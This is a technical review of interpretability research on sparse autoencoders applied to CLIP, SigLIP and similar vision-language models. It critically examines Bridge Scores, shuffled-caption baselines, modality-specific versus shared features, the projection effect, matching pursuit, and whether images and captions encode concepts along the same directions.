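Any dictionary that reconstructs the embeddings well therefore has roughly the same total Bridge Score. If matching image-caption pairs have a positive average similarity, some feature pairs must have positive Bridge Scores in any such dictionary, so finding bridges is not evidence that the dictionary's features are the units CLIP uses to match images with captions. Dictionaries can differ in how this total is distributed, for example between a shared feature's bridge with itself and pairs of unimodal features.

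### Published examples

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a bridge from a SigLIP feature that fires on pictures of many disorganised things. The text features that score highest with it fire on captions about a large group of vases, several sandwiches, or a line of briefcases or elephants. These captions have little in common except that they describe more than one of something. Papadimitriou and colleagues take this as a hint that SigLIP has learned a representation of "several" that spans images and text.

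That reading is plausible, but the score favours general text features in a case like this. An image feature for clutter fires on pictures of toys, vases and sandwiches. A text feature for toys fires on only a few of the matching captions, so its average product with the clutter feature is small. A text feature for "several" or "a group of" can fire on many more of them and get a higher score, even if it is no better aligned with the image feature.

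Papadimitriou and colleagues also find that bridges often link clusters of related features. An image feature can have bridges to several text features, each of which has bridges to several image features. They give "red bus" and "wooden texture" as examples of such links in a shorter account for the Kempner Institute. They released an interactive map, VLM-Explore, where users can select a feature and see its strongest bridges.

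Some of this pattern is expected from how the score works. The autoencoders in the study use about five active features per input, so an image and its caption produce about 25 feature pairs. A photograph of a red bus could activate image features for buses, redness and streets, and its caption could activate text features for the same three things. All nine pairs then fire together, although only three join features for the same thing. The cosine should lower the scores of the other six, as it did for the boat and the dog, but it brings a score to zero only if the two features' directions are at right angles. A many-to-many link may therefore show that two features have related meanings, or only that the things they stand for tend to appear in the same scenes.

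### Comparing with shuffled captions

Two unrelated features that fire often can have a higher Bridge Score than two related features that fire rarely. Suppose an unrelated image feature and text feature each fire independently on 40 per cent of inputs, with an activation of 0.5. They fire together on 16 per cent of pairs, so their average product is 0.04. If their cosine is 0.1, their Bridge Score is 0.004. Suppose also that an image feature and a text feature for yaks fire together at 0.5 on one pair in 10,000 and have a cosine of 0.7. Their score is 0.0000175, less than a two-hundredth of the unrelated pair's.

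The usual way to correct for this is to pair each image with a random caption and compute the score again. On average, this replaces the mean of the products with the product of the means. Subtracting the result from the original score leaves the covariance of the two activations, multiplied by the cosine:

$$B_{ij}-B_{ij}^{\mathrm{shuffled}}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_i(x),z_j(y)\big)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

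The table applies this to the dogs and boats.

| Image feature | Text feature | Bridge Score | Score with shuffled captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 0.1500 | 0.1125 | 0.0375 |
| Dog | Boat | 0 | 0.0075 | −0.0075 |
| Boat | Dog | 0.0100 | 0.0150 | −0.0050 |
| Boat | Boat | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| Total | | 0.2100 | 0.1600 | 0.0500 |

About three-quarters of the total remains when the captions are random. The dog bridge is three times as strong as the boat bridge before the correction but only one and a half times as strong after it, because much of the difference came from dogs being common. The link between the boat image feature and the dog text feature becomes negative, since the two fire together less often than they would by chance.

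The correction matters because CLIP's loss depends only on differences between cosines. The uncorrected scores sum to the average similarity of matching pairs, while the corrected scores sum to that average minus the average similarity of random pairs. In the four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied, images and texts are on average almost at right angles, so the shuffled scores of a real dictionary probably sum to a small number. Individual shuffled scores could still be large, with positive and negative ones cancelling out.

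Even the corrected score does not measure how useful a bridge is for retrieval, where the right caption has to score higher than the closest wrong ones. Suppose the captions for the photograph of a dog on a boat were "a dog on a boat" and "a dog on a beach". The dog features, the strongest bridge in the example, would add the same 0.20 to the photograph's similarity with each caption, so only the boat features could separate them. *SPARC* (2026) proves more generally that, when a sparse autoencoder is applied to the query, a feature whose direction has the same dot product with two candidates contributes nothing to the choice between them.

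In the examples Papadimitriou and colleagues give, the highest-scoring pairs often make sense to a human reader. The paper reports no comparison with shuffled captions, so it is unclear how much stronger the bridges are than expected by chance. It also reports no intervention, such as removing the two features of a bridge and checking whether retrieval gets worse, so it is unclear whether the model's performance depends on the bridges.

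In later work, *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders for images and for text, then paired features by the correlation of their activations on matching inputs. Correlation corrects for how often each feature fires, and they measured the similarity of the directions separately. An image feature and a text feature for baseball, for example, had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58. Comparing the two numbers shows whether features that fire together also point the same way, which their product can't show. Correlation has the opposite weakness to the Bridge Score, because two features that each fire on only one pair in the dataset have a correlation of 1 if it is the same pair.

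*SAVERA* (2026) tests links between sparse features by intervention, in a captioning system that connects a frozen vision model to a frozen language model. Intervening on features selected for their association across modalities increased the system's mentions of the target object by 5.1 percentage points and its accuracy on questions about the object by 3.5 points. Intervening on randomly selected features increased mentions by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that associations between image and text features can have a causal role in such a system. It does not validate the Bridge Score on CLIP, because the system, features and selection method are all different.

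### How much of the similarity comes from unimodal pairs?

Since the scores add up to the average similarity of matching pairs, one can ask what share of the total comes from pairs of unimodal features. Dhimoïla and colleagues measure this with a ratio that they call $\rho$:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{sum of }B_{ij}\text{ where at least one feature is shared}}{\text{sum of }B_{ij}\text{ where both features are unimodal}}$$

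The same modality-score cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 decide which features count as shared. When $\rho$ is above 1, pairs with at least one shared feature contribute more than half of the total. Pairs of unimodal features contribute $1/(1+\rho)$ of the total, which is a quarter when $\rho$ is 3.

They computed $\rho$ for six models, using matching-pursuit dictionaries, and measured how much recall@1 fell when they removed all the unimodal features. The values below are for dictionaries trained without the extra term that rewards sharing. That term raises $\rho$ in all six models.

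| Model | $\rho$ | Share from pairs of unimodal features | Recall@1 lost without unimodal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 75% | 0.224 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 39% | 0.039 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 20% | 0.037 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 10% | 0.001 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 42% | 0.023 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 58% | 0.007 |

The claim that unimodal features work in pairs to align images with text fits the smaller CLIP model well. Three-quarters of its total comes from such pairs, and removing unimodal features seriously damages retrieval. In four of the six models, however, $\rho$ is above 1 and most of the total involves a shared feature. For the larger OpenCLIP model, pairs of unimodal features make up only a tenth of the total, and removing unimodal features hardly changes retrieval.

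The result also depends on the dictionary. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary on the same CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings, first with eight features per dimension and about 20 active features, then with 64 features per dimension and about 50 active features. JumpReLU, in the table, keeps a score only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

| Selection rule | $\rho$, 8 features per dimension | Recall@1 lost | $\rho$, 64 features per dimension | Recall@1 lost |
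|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.134 | 1.71 | −0.024 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.41 | 0.028 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 0.089 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

With the smaller dictionaries, the share from pairs of unimodal features ranges from 34 per cent for TopK to 75 per cent for matching pursuit, even though the embeddings are the same. With the larger dictionaries, $\rho$ is above 1 for every rule. So even for one CLIP model, the answer to whether it aligns images and captions mainly through pairs of unimodal features depends on the dictionary.

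The dictionary most like the one that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on CLIP is BatchTopK with eight features per dimension, which also has 4,096 features. Its $\rho$ is 0.97, so pairs of unimodal features and pairs with a shared feature contribute almost equally to the alignment. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and different numbers of active features. Even so, pairs of unimodal features are unlikely to contribute nearly all of the alignment in such a dictionary, or only a minor part of it.

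A $\rho$ of 1 does not mean that shared and unimodal features are equally important, because the top of the fraction includes every pair with at least one shared feature, even if the other is unimodal. Suppose shared features supply 30 per cent of the activation on images and 30 per cent on captions, and the bridge total is spread evenly over all the activation. Pairs in which both features are unimodal then account for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the total, and the remaining 51 per cent gives a $\rho$ of 1.04. This would suggest that shared features carry most of the alignment, although they supply only 30 per cent of the activation. The wide cut-offs also raise $\rho$, because they count some features that fire mostly on one modality as shared.

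Dhimoïla and colleagues use a second ratio, called functional and distributional agreement, that does account for how much energy the shared features have. It replaces the average product of activations with the best matching of the images' energy to the captions' energy across features, where matches between similar directions are preferred. In all six models, shared features carried 2.6 to 9.8 times as much of the alignment as expected from their energy. This is partly built into the measure, because a shared feature can match its image energy with its own text energy, at a cosine of 1, while an image-only feature has to match with a different feature at a lower cosine.

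The recall figures are better evidence of which features retrieval depends on, because they come from an intervention. They broadly agree with $\rho$ for the small CLIP dictionaries in the last table, where the two rules with the lowest $\rho$ lose the most recall. SigLIP2 is the clearest exception. Pairs of unimodal features supply 58 per cent of its bridge total, yet removing all unimodal features lowers recall@1 by only 0.007. This loss is small even relative to SigLIP2's unusually low starting recall on LAION.

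One possible explanation is that $\rho$, like the Bridge Score, includes similarity that is the same for every caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a few high-energy unimodal features in their matching-pursuit dictionaries that act almost as constant markers of "image" or "text". If an image marker and a text marker both fire at 0.6 and have a cosine of 0.3, their Bridge Score is 0.11, more than twice that of the boat features in the example. But they add the same 0.11 to an image's similarity with every caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that a component whose dot product is the same with every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, so removing it does not reduce recall. Recomputing $\rho$ from scores corrected with shuffled captions would test this explanation, since a constant marker's score would then be zero.

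## Why can a feature fire on one modality when its direction does not separate the two?

A feature's modality score depends on which inputs the autoencoder selects it for, not on whether its direction separates images from captions. The images and captions could lie at opposite ends of an image-only feature's direction, or they could be thoroughly mixed along it. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features whose directions mix images and captions in their four models, although almost all the energy in their dictionaries belongs to features that fire on one modality.

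### Using each feature as a classifier

Their test uses a feature's direction and ignores its activations. It takes the dot product of every embedding with that direction and measures how well the results separate images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team interprets 0.5 as a sign that the feature may encode meaning independent of modality.

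The results are histograms of accuracy for each model, without percentages. When all features count equally, a large proportion have accuracy close to 0.5, most clearly in CLIP and AIMv2. Weighting by energy shifts the histograms towards 1, because many of the most heavily used features are near-perfect classifiers, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Features with lower accuracy still receive significant energy. The near-chance features mostly have low energy, and low-energy features are also the ones that change between training runs. The team does not describe SigLIP and SigLIP2 individually.

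A direction that separates images from captions with accuracy near 1 may still mostly encode something other than modality. The modality axis is the line from the average caption embedding to the average image embedding. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO, the two averages are 0.82 apart. An embedding of length 1 spread evenly over 512 dimensions has a typical component of about 0.044 in each. If the dot products are normally distributed with that standard deviation, a direction with a cosine of 0.03 to the modality axis classifies about 61 per cent of embeddings correctly, one with a cosine of 0.1 about 82 per cent, and one with a cosine of 0.3 over 99 per cent. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 has 9 per cent of its squared length along the axis, and the rest could encode "red" or "two women". Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so these figures are rough.

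An accuracy near 0.5 can also occur because a feature is rare. Suppose a feature stands for yaks, 1 per cent of the images show yaks, and the direction gives those images much higher dot products than any other input, including captions about yaks. This direction is as image-specific as a yak direction can be, but a classifier that relies on it recognises only the yak images. With equal numbers of images and captions, and the other dot products thoroughly mixed, its accuracy is about 0.505. Dhimoïla and colleagues similarly point out that, because the features in their dictionaries are sparse, the inputs that activate one hardly affect the overall distribution of dot products. So a rare feature may fire on one modality and score near chance on the probe without any contradiction. A fairer test would use only the matching pairs in which the feature fires on the image, the caption or both.

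In a similar probe, Dhimoïla and colleagues centred the embeddings and scored each unimodal feature by how accurately its direction identified the modality it fires on. A shared feature scored 1 if its direction was at chance and 0 if it separated the modalities perfectly. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the energy-weighted average of these scores was between 0.85 and 0.89 for the five kinds of dictionary. BatchTopK, the rule that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, scored 0.89. If unimodal features held half of the energy in that dictionary, their average accuracy would have to be at least 0.78, even if every shared feature scored 1. So for heavily used features, direction and firing probably agree more often than not.

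In their matching-pursuit dictionaries, Dhimoïla and colleagues found a significant number of unimodal features whose directions predict the opposite modality. For example, a feature may fire only on images even though its direction has higher dot products with captions than with images. These features almost disappear when the researchers add a training term that rewards sharing across modalities.

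### The projection effect

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to what they call the SAE projection effect, where "projection" means the step that selects which features fire. A feature whose direction does not separate images from captions can still be selected for only one of them, because selection depends on more than the feature's direction.

Suppose an autoencoder uses TopK with $k=2$, and a "dog" feature scores 0.30 on both a photograph of a dog and its caption. On the photograph, the next-best features score 0.25 and 0.20, so TopK keeps "dog" and the feature at 0.25. On the caption, two text features score 0.50 and 0.40, so TopK keeps those and drops "dog". To be kept, "dog" had to beat 0.20 on the photograph but 0.40 on the caption. If this happens with every dog photograph and its caption, the feature has a modality score of 1, even though its raw score is the same in both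 modalities.

Training would probably make the imbalance worse, because it updates only the features that TopK selects. The "dog" feature would adapt to photographs alone, and the text features would come to represent whatever the captions contain about dogs.

Selection can also favour one modality when the competition is equally strong on both sides. The probe tests the feature's direction, which the decoder uses, but the encoder's own weights determine the raw score. Write $d$ for the direction of the "dog" feature and $m$ for the modality axis, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Let the photograph contain $0.30\,d+0.40\,m$ and the caption $0.30\,d-0.40\,m$. The direction $d$ gives both a dot product of 0.30. But if the encoder has learned the weights $w=d+0.3\,m$, the scores are

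$$0.30+0.3\times0.40=0.42\quad\text{and}\quad 0.30-0.3\times0.40=0.18$$

If the competing features score 0.25 and 0.20 on both inputs, the feature fires on the photograph and not on the caption. The same can happen under ReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active features. An offset of −0.25 would give an activation of 0.17 on the photograph and zero on the caption.

Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate the projection effect with a diagram, and their encoder formula shows that it is possible, but they do not test it. They do not compare a feature's raw scores on images and captions before selection, or count how often text features displace a near-chance feature. These measurements would also distinguish competition between features from a bias in the encoder weights, which the paper treats together.

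Indirect evidence from other dictionary types does not favour competition as the main cause. Under ReLU, every feature with a positive score fires regardless of the others' scores, so if competition were responsible, a ReLU dictionary should split less by modality than a TopK one. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' results for CLIP with eight features per dimension, ReLU instead had the lower $\rho$ (0.46 against 1.98), so more of its image–caption similarity came from pairs of unimodal features, and it lost more recall without unimodal features. With 64 features per dimension, the difference in $\rho$ nearly vanished and ReLU no longer lost any recall. The comparison is imperfect because the ReLU sparsity penalty discourages redundant features during training, which creates a milder form of competition.

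Sparsity does not always split features by modality. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trained CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings, and most of the resulting features fire on both images and text. Unlike the training of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this training compares images with captions throughout, so either the pairing or the change to the embeddings could explain the difference.

The projection-effect explanation also assumes that "dog" has the same direction in both modalities. If CLIP encodes a concept along different directions for images and text, as Lee and colleagues argue, a dictionary could have two "dog" features without any distortion from selection.

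### Choosing features one at a time

If selection causes the split, a different selection method should reduce it. Costa and colleagues proposed one in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, based on matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 1993. It replaces the single round of scoring with several:

1. Take the dot product of the embedding with every feature direction.
2. Select the feature with the highest score and use the score as its activation.
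3. Subtract the activation times the direction from the embedding, which leaves a residual.
4. Score every feature again on the residual, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Subtracting a feature also lowers the scores of features that resemble it. If feature $i$ has just been selected with score $s_i$, the new score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j'=s_j-s_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

In the dog example, suppose the two text features are at right angles to "dog" and have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, because both point towards the region where captions lie.

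| Step | First text feature | Second text feature | "Dog" | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | First text feature |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | "Dog" |

The second text feature had a high score largely because it overlapped with the first. Once matching pursuit removes this overlap, it selects "dog" second, so "dog" fires on the caption as well as the photograph. This also improves the reconstruction. With raw scores as activations, the squared error for a caption of length 1 is 0.75 after the first text feature alone. Adding "dog" reduces it to 0.66, but adding the second text feature at its original 0.40, as TopK would, raises it to 0.83 because this counts the overlap twice. A trained encoder could avoid this by learning smaller activations, whereas matching pursuit never increases the error.

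Matching pursuit helps only if the competing features overlap. In this example, the cosine between the two text features must be above 0.2. Below that, the second text feature keeps a score above 0.30 and is still selected ahead of "dog".

The method also removes the bias caused by separate encoder weights, because it scores features with the same directions it uses to rebuild the embedding. A change in the split could therefore come from the repeated subtraction or from removing the separate encoder. A TopK autoencoder with encoder weights tied to its feature directions would distinguish these two causes, but Costa and colleagues do not report one for these models.

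Residuals may also explain the features in Dhimoïla and colleagues' dictionaries whose directions predict the wrong modality. The probe uses whole embeddings, but after the first step matching pursuit scores features only against the residual. Suppose a feature has a dot product of 0.05 with an image embedding, and a cosine of −0.4 with an "image" marker that fires at 0.60. After the marker is subtracted, the feature's score is 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29, which could be enough for it to be selected. On whole embeddings, the same feature would look like a poor match for images.

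### Modality scores with matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with standard autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used all of COCO, about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions. Their dictionaries had 25 features per embedding dimension, with five active features per input. They computed the modality score from mean activations, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did, and divided the text energy by five to account for the larger number of captions.

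That correction is right for summed activations, but it would move a balanced feature from 0.5 to 0.83 if applied to averages. Costa and colleagues report the same overall pattern when they normalise each modality separately, so the choice probably does not matter much.

In all four models, the standard autoencoders gave a distribution with peaks near 0 and 1. Matching pursuit gave a much flatter one, with many features near 0.5. The paper shows both as histograms but doesn't report what fraction of features are shared. The histograms count each feature once, so they don't show how much energy the features near 0.5 receive.

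Costa and colleagues hypothesize that the early steps account for the modality-specific part of an embedding and the later steps for what images and captions share. In their illustration, a picture of a zebra and the caption "a zebra in the savannah" first activate separate features and then a shared "zebra" feature. They do not test this directly by reporting modality scores at each step. If the hypothesis is right, features selected first should have scores near 0 or 1, and features selected last should have scores closer to 0.5.

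Dhimoïla and colleagues' results fit the first half of this account. In their matching-pursuit dictionaries, the unimodal features with the highest energy are nearly identical. One group of text features has an average cosine of 0.96, and no two of them fire on the same input. Together they fire on 46 per cent of inputs, which is about 92 per cent of the texts if half the inputs are text. Almost every text seems to activate exactly one version of a "text" marker. Subtracting that version leaves the others with about 4 per cent of the score they shared with it, which explains why they never fire together.

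In the same paper, Costa and colleagues found a more general advantage for matching pursuit on synthetic data. The data contained 20 concepts arranged as parents and children, where a child could be active only if its parent was. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders tended to mix the parent's direction into the child's, while matching pursuit recovered both correctly when concepts at the same level were not too similar. If we treat "text" as a parent and "dog" as its child, a standard autoencoder would learn a combined "dog in text" feature. But each child in the test had only one parent, and a shared "dog" feature would need two, "image" and "text", so the test doesn't establish that matching pursuit finds concepts common to both modalities.

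### Do the results on matching pursuit conflict?

Dhimoïla and colleagues' measurements seem to conflict with Costa and colleagues' finding that plain matching pursuit has more shared features. Of the five dictionary types that Dhimoïla and colleagues compared for CLIP ViT-B/32, plain matching pursuit had the lowest $\rho$ at both sizes, so by this measure it relies the most on pairs of unimodal features.

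Both findings can be true of the same dictionary. In the earlier example, an image marker and a text marker always fire at 0.6 and have a Bridge Score of 0.108. Suppose the dictionary also has 100 shared features, whose directions are orthogonal to the markers and to each other. Each fires at 0.15 on both the image and the text in 2 per cent of the pairs, so it contributes 0.00045 through its bridge with itself, and together they contribute 0.045. A histogram of modality scores would have 100 of the 102 features at exactly 0.5, yet $\rho$ would be 0.045/0.108, or about 0.42.

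Matching pursuit may be especially prone to this because it sets the activation of the first feature it selects to the embedding's full dot product with that feature's direction. If the first feature is usually a marker, the marker gets the largest possible activation, which lowers $\rho$.

However, the markers can't easily explain the loss of recall. Among the smaller dictionaries, matching pursuit lost the most recall without its unimodal features. Removing a constant marker would not change the ranking, so some of the removed features must have carried information that distinguishes one caption from another. The markers could carry some of it themselves, because they are not exact copies. Two directions with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector of length about 0.3, or 0.17 at an activation of 0.6. That is comparable to the margin in cosine that a matching caption needs to outrank the others.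 Whether the information was in the markers or in ordinary unimodal features, matching pursuit did not move all the content that CLIP uses for matching into shared features.

The two sets of experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Costa and colleagues used COCO captions, which people wrote to describe the photographs, while Dhimoïla and colleagues used text from the web, which often contains names, brands or prices that are not visible in the picture. The dictionaries differ in size, and those of Dhimoïla and colleagues use about 20 or 50 active features per input instead of five. Their version of matching pursuit also selects the feature with the largest absolute score, so an activation can be negative. If the modality score is computed from squared activations, a direction that scores +0.5 on images and −0.5 on captions would have a modality score of 0.5 and count as shared,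 even though it separates the modalities perfectly.

Neither team published both measures for the same dictionary. To tell whether the shared features near 0.5 contribute much to the matching or are merely numerous, we would need an energy-weighted histogram for Costa and colleagues' matching-pursuit dictionaries and the recall those dictionaries lose without their unimodal features.

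## Do images and captions encode the same concept along the same direction?

The projection effect explanation assumes that CLIP has one direction for "dog". Lee and colleagues argue in a 2026 ICML workshop paper that CLIP and similar models have two, one for dogs in images and another for dogs in text. They call this cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

*Hide and Seek* (2026), which uses CLIP to explain the behaviour of other models, makes a simpler assumption. It treats the embedding of a dog photograph as the average image embedding plus a "dog" vector, and the embedding of a caption about a dog as the average text embedding plus the same vector. Under this assumption, the modalities differ by a constant offset, and each concept has the same direction in both.

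### Measuring the distance between paired features

A dictionary feature has one direction, so a feature that fires on both photographs and captions cannot show whether the two encode its concept along different directions. Lee and colleagues therefore used their separate image and text dictionaries, trained on COCO data for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model from Meta. Each dictionary had 8,192 features and used TopK to keep eight active per input.

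They computed the correlation between every image feature and every text feature on matching inputs, up to 67 million feature pairs per model, and took a high correlation as a sign that two features stand for the same concept. For each pair, they also computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two features' directions.

More strongly correlated pairs tended to have smaller distances. But even among pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, the distances centred on a value well above zero in all four models, and larger versions of the models showed the same pattern. The results are shown as histograms without averages, though Lee and colleagues later set the distance in a simulation to 0.5 to match the level they had observed. The baseball features, with a correlation of 0.67, are 0.42 apart (an angle of about 55 degrees), and a pair for policemen is 0.50 apart (about 60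 degrees).

The paired directions are clearly related but far from identical. Two random directions in CLIP's 512 dimensions would almost always have a cosine distance between 0.9 and 1.1. CLIP's training does not require the paired directions to match more closely. If every concept's image and text directions had a cosine of 0.5 and different concepts were at right angles, a photograph and a caption with the same content would have a cosine of 0.5, and a mismatched pair would have a cosine near 0. That gap of about 0.5 is more than three times the roughly 0.15 that nearly satisfies CLIP's loss, so the loss allows a concept to have separate image and text directions.

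### Why reconstruction alone favours two features

Lee and colleagues write the embeddings $x$ of an image and $y$ of its caption as

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ in images and $\psi_i$ is its direction in text. The strengths $z_i$ are the same in both sums, so an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. All concepts have the same high probability of being absent from an input, and each is absent or present independently of the others.

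By their Corollary 1, a dictionary with at least two features per concept has the lowest reconstruction loss, as concepts become rarer, when it has a separate feature for each image direction and each text direction. The proof relies on the fact that when concepts are very rare, nearly every input that contains any concept contains only one, so the loss depends almost entirely on how well the dictionary reconstructs single directions.

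Suppose "dog" is the only concept, with direction (0.87, 0.50) in images and (0.87, −0.50) in text, so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The best single feature lies halfway between them, at (1, 0), and reconstructs either input as (0.87, 0), with a squared error of 0.50² = 0.25. Two features, one along each direction, reconstruct both inputs perfectly. The reconstruction loss has no term that favors using the same feature for both, so it is lower with two features.

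A third dictionary would do just as well if it could use two features at once.

| Dictionary | Active features per input | Squared error, photograph | Squared error, caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "dog" feature at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate image and text "dog" features | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared "dog" feature and two modality markers, (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared "dog" feature and two modality markers | 2 | 0 | 0 |

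Corollary 1 excludes the last row because the theory allows only one active feature per input. Lee and colleagues state this in a footnote and use more active features in their experiments. With eight active features, a marker takes one and leaves room for seven concepts, so a photograph with eight concepts loses its weakest.

The shared dictionary is also much smaller, with 1,002 features instead of 2,000 for 1,000 concepts, provided that the image and text directions differ in the same way for every concept. If the difference varies between concepts, a single pair of markers cannot correct them all, and separate features are better. So Corollary 1 gives a good reason to split features when the differences vary, but a weaker one when all concepts share the same offset.

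### When features are scarce

Theorem 1 covers dictionaries with fewer than two features per concept, where some directions must share a feature. Lee and colleagues show that the best dictionary sorts all the image and text directions into one group per feature, and each feature points along the best single direction for its group. When concepts are equally strong, directions separated by a small angle tend to share a feature, regardless of what they represent.

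A dictionary with too few features doesn't reliably learn features shared between images and text. Suppose it has three features for four directions: "dog" and "wolf", each in images and in text. The image and text directions of each animal have a cosine of 0.5, and the two animals have a cosine of 0.7 within each modality. Merging two equally strong directions with cosine $c$ adds $1-c$ to the total error. Merging "dog" in images with "dog" in text adds 0.5, but merging "dog" with "wolf" in images adds only 0.3. So a dictionary with the lowest error can have one image feature for both animals and a separate text feature for each.

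Lee and colleagues also tested a shared dictionary on simulated embeddings with known directions. The data had 1,024 concepts common to images and text, 512 only in images and 512 only in text. When a common concept's image and text directions were close but not identical, the shared dictionary merged them and had larger errors than two separate dictionaries with the same total size. The shared dictionary did better when the directions were identical.

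The merging is unexpected under Corollary 1, because the shared dictionary had 8,192 features for 3,072 distinct directions. Some features may never have fired, which Lee and colleagues suggest can reduce a dictionary's effective size, or training may have failed to find the best dictionary. Either way, results about the lowest possible loss do not guarantee what a trained autoencoder will do.

Lee and colleagues do not connect the measured distances to the split in a real shared dictionary. One could check whether the feature pairs that are furthest apart across the separate dictionaries are also the ones a shared dictionary splits. Without this check, their abstract's claim that heterogeneity is "a key driver" of the split rests on the theory and the simulation.

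### Does a modality gap imply different directions?

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues argue that a modality gap makes heterogeneity unavoidable. If every concept had the same direction in both modalities, the two sums in their model would be identical, so each image would have the same embedding as its caption and the average cosine between matching pairs would be 1. Since it is below 1, at least one concept must have a different direction in each modality.

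This argument is valid within the model, but it proves little about CLIP because it counts any average cosine below 1 between matching pairs as a gap. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) also uses the average cosine of matching pairs, but as a score in which higher values mean a smaller gap. The definition here is much stricter. Centring each modality makes the difference in means zero, but a gap would still remain under this definition unless the two embeddings in every pair pointed in exactly the same direction.

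The conclusion also requires only one concept to have different directions in images and text. A "concept" that just marks the modality would be enough, even if "dog", "snow" and every other concept had the same direction in both.

The argument depends most heavily on the assumption that an image and its caption have the same code. In the toy dictionary from the start of the report, every feature has the same direction in both modalities, but the cosine between the photograph of a dog in the snow and the caption "a husky" is 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.64 × 0.28 ≈ 0.76. It is below 1 entirely because their content differs.

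The same appendix suggests a cause. CLIP's training raises the similarity of matching pairs, and in the model a concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to the average square of its strength when present. The formula assumes every concept is equally frequent, but if frequency varied, the contribution would also be proportional to frequency. Frequent concepts may therefore receive more pressure to align than rare ones.

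This predicts larger distances for rarer concepts, but Lee and colleagues do not report distances by frequency. Even if they found this pattern, it would be hard to interpret, because autoencoders also estimate the directions of rare features less consistently.

### Would two dictionaries for the same modality agree any better?

A cosine distance of 0.42 is surprising only if the distance between two dictionaries trained on the same modality would be much smaller. Lee and colleagues do not report that comparison. They could have trained a second image dictionary from different starting weights, paired its features with those of the first by correlation on the same images, and measured the distances in the same way.

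When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their SigLIP2 dictionary, matched features were on average 0.84 apart over the whole dictionary but only 0.08 apart among the 512 features with the most energy. A distance of 0.42 would therefore be far more than retraining produces if most of the highly correlated pairs were energetic features, but unremarkable if most were rare.

Results for language models are also mixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of features recurred across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely measure consistency, reports a score of about 0.80 between runs for well-trained TopK dictionaries.

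In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched features between dictionaries trained on a late layer of SigLIP's image encoder. In 1,222 of 2,560 matched pairs, either the decoder directions or the encoder weights had a cosine of 0.7 or less. These dictionaries represent image patches, so the figure is only a rough guide to dictionaries trained on the final embedding.

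A simple calculation shows how much the baseline could change the conclusion. Suppose each dictionary estimates a feature's true direction with some random error, and the errors are independent. If two dictionaries for the same modality have an average cosine of $r$, and $r$ is the same for images and text, then

$$\cos_{\text{measured}}=r\cdot\cos_{\text{true}}$$

The baseball features have a measured cosine of 0.58.

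| Cosine between two dictionaries for the same modality | True cosine implied for the baseball pair |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.58 | 1.00 |

A substantial difference in direction remains in the first two rows. Estimation error accounts for all of the difference in the last row. The first two rows seem more likely to describe the baseball pair because baseball is a common subject in COCO, but we can't assume this for every highly correlated pair. Lee and colleagues exclude features that never fire but report no minimum number of activations. Among millions of pairs, some rare features will be highly correlated because they happen to fire on the same few inputs.

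Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that change between runs often span the same low-dimensional region, although each run divides the region differently. An image dictionary and a text dictionary could likewise divide one "baseball" region differently. Comparing the regions spanned by several related features would be less sensitive to this difference than comparing features one pair at a time.

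### Could a constant offset produce the distances?

*Hide and Seek* models image and text embeddings as differing only in their averages. An autoencoder trained on images has to represent the average image embedding, which it can do by adding a constant vector to every reconstruction, using a marker feature, or spreading the average over its concept features. In the last case, every image feature tilts towards the average image embedding and every text feature towards the average text embedding, so features for the same concept point in different directions.

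Lee and colleagues do not test this by centring each modality before training. They state in a footnote that their autoencoders have bias terms, but not whether one of these is a constant added to the reconstruction. They follow the training protocol of Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose reconstruction formula has no such constant.

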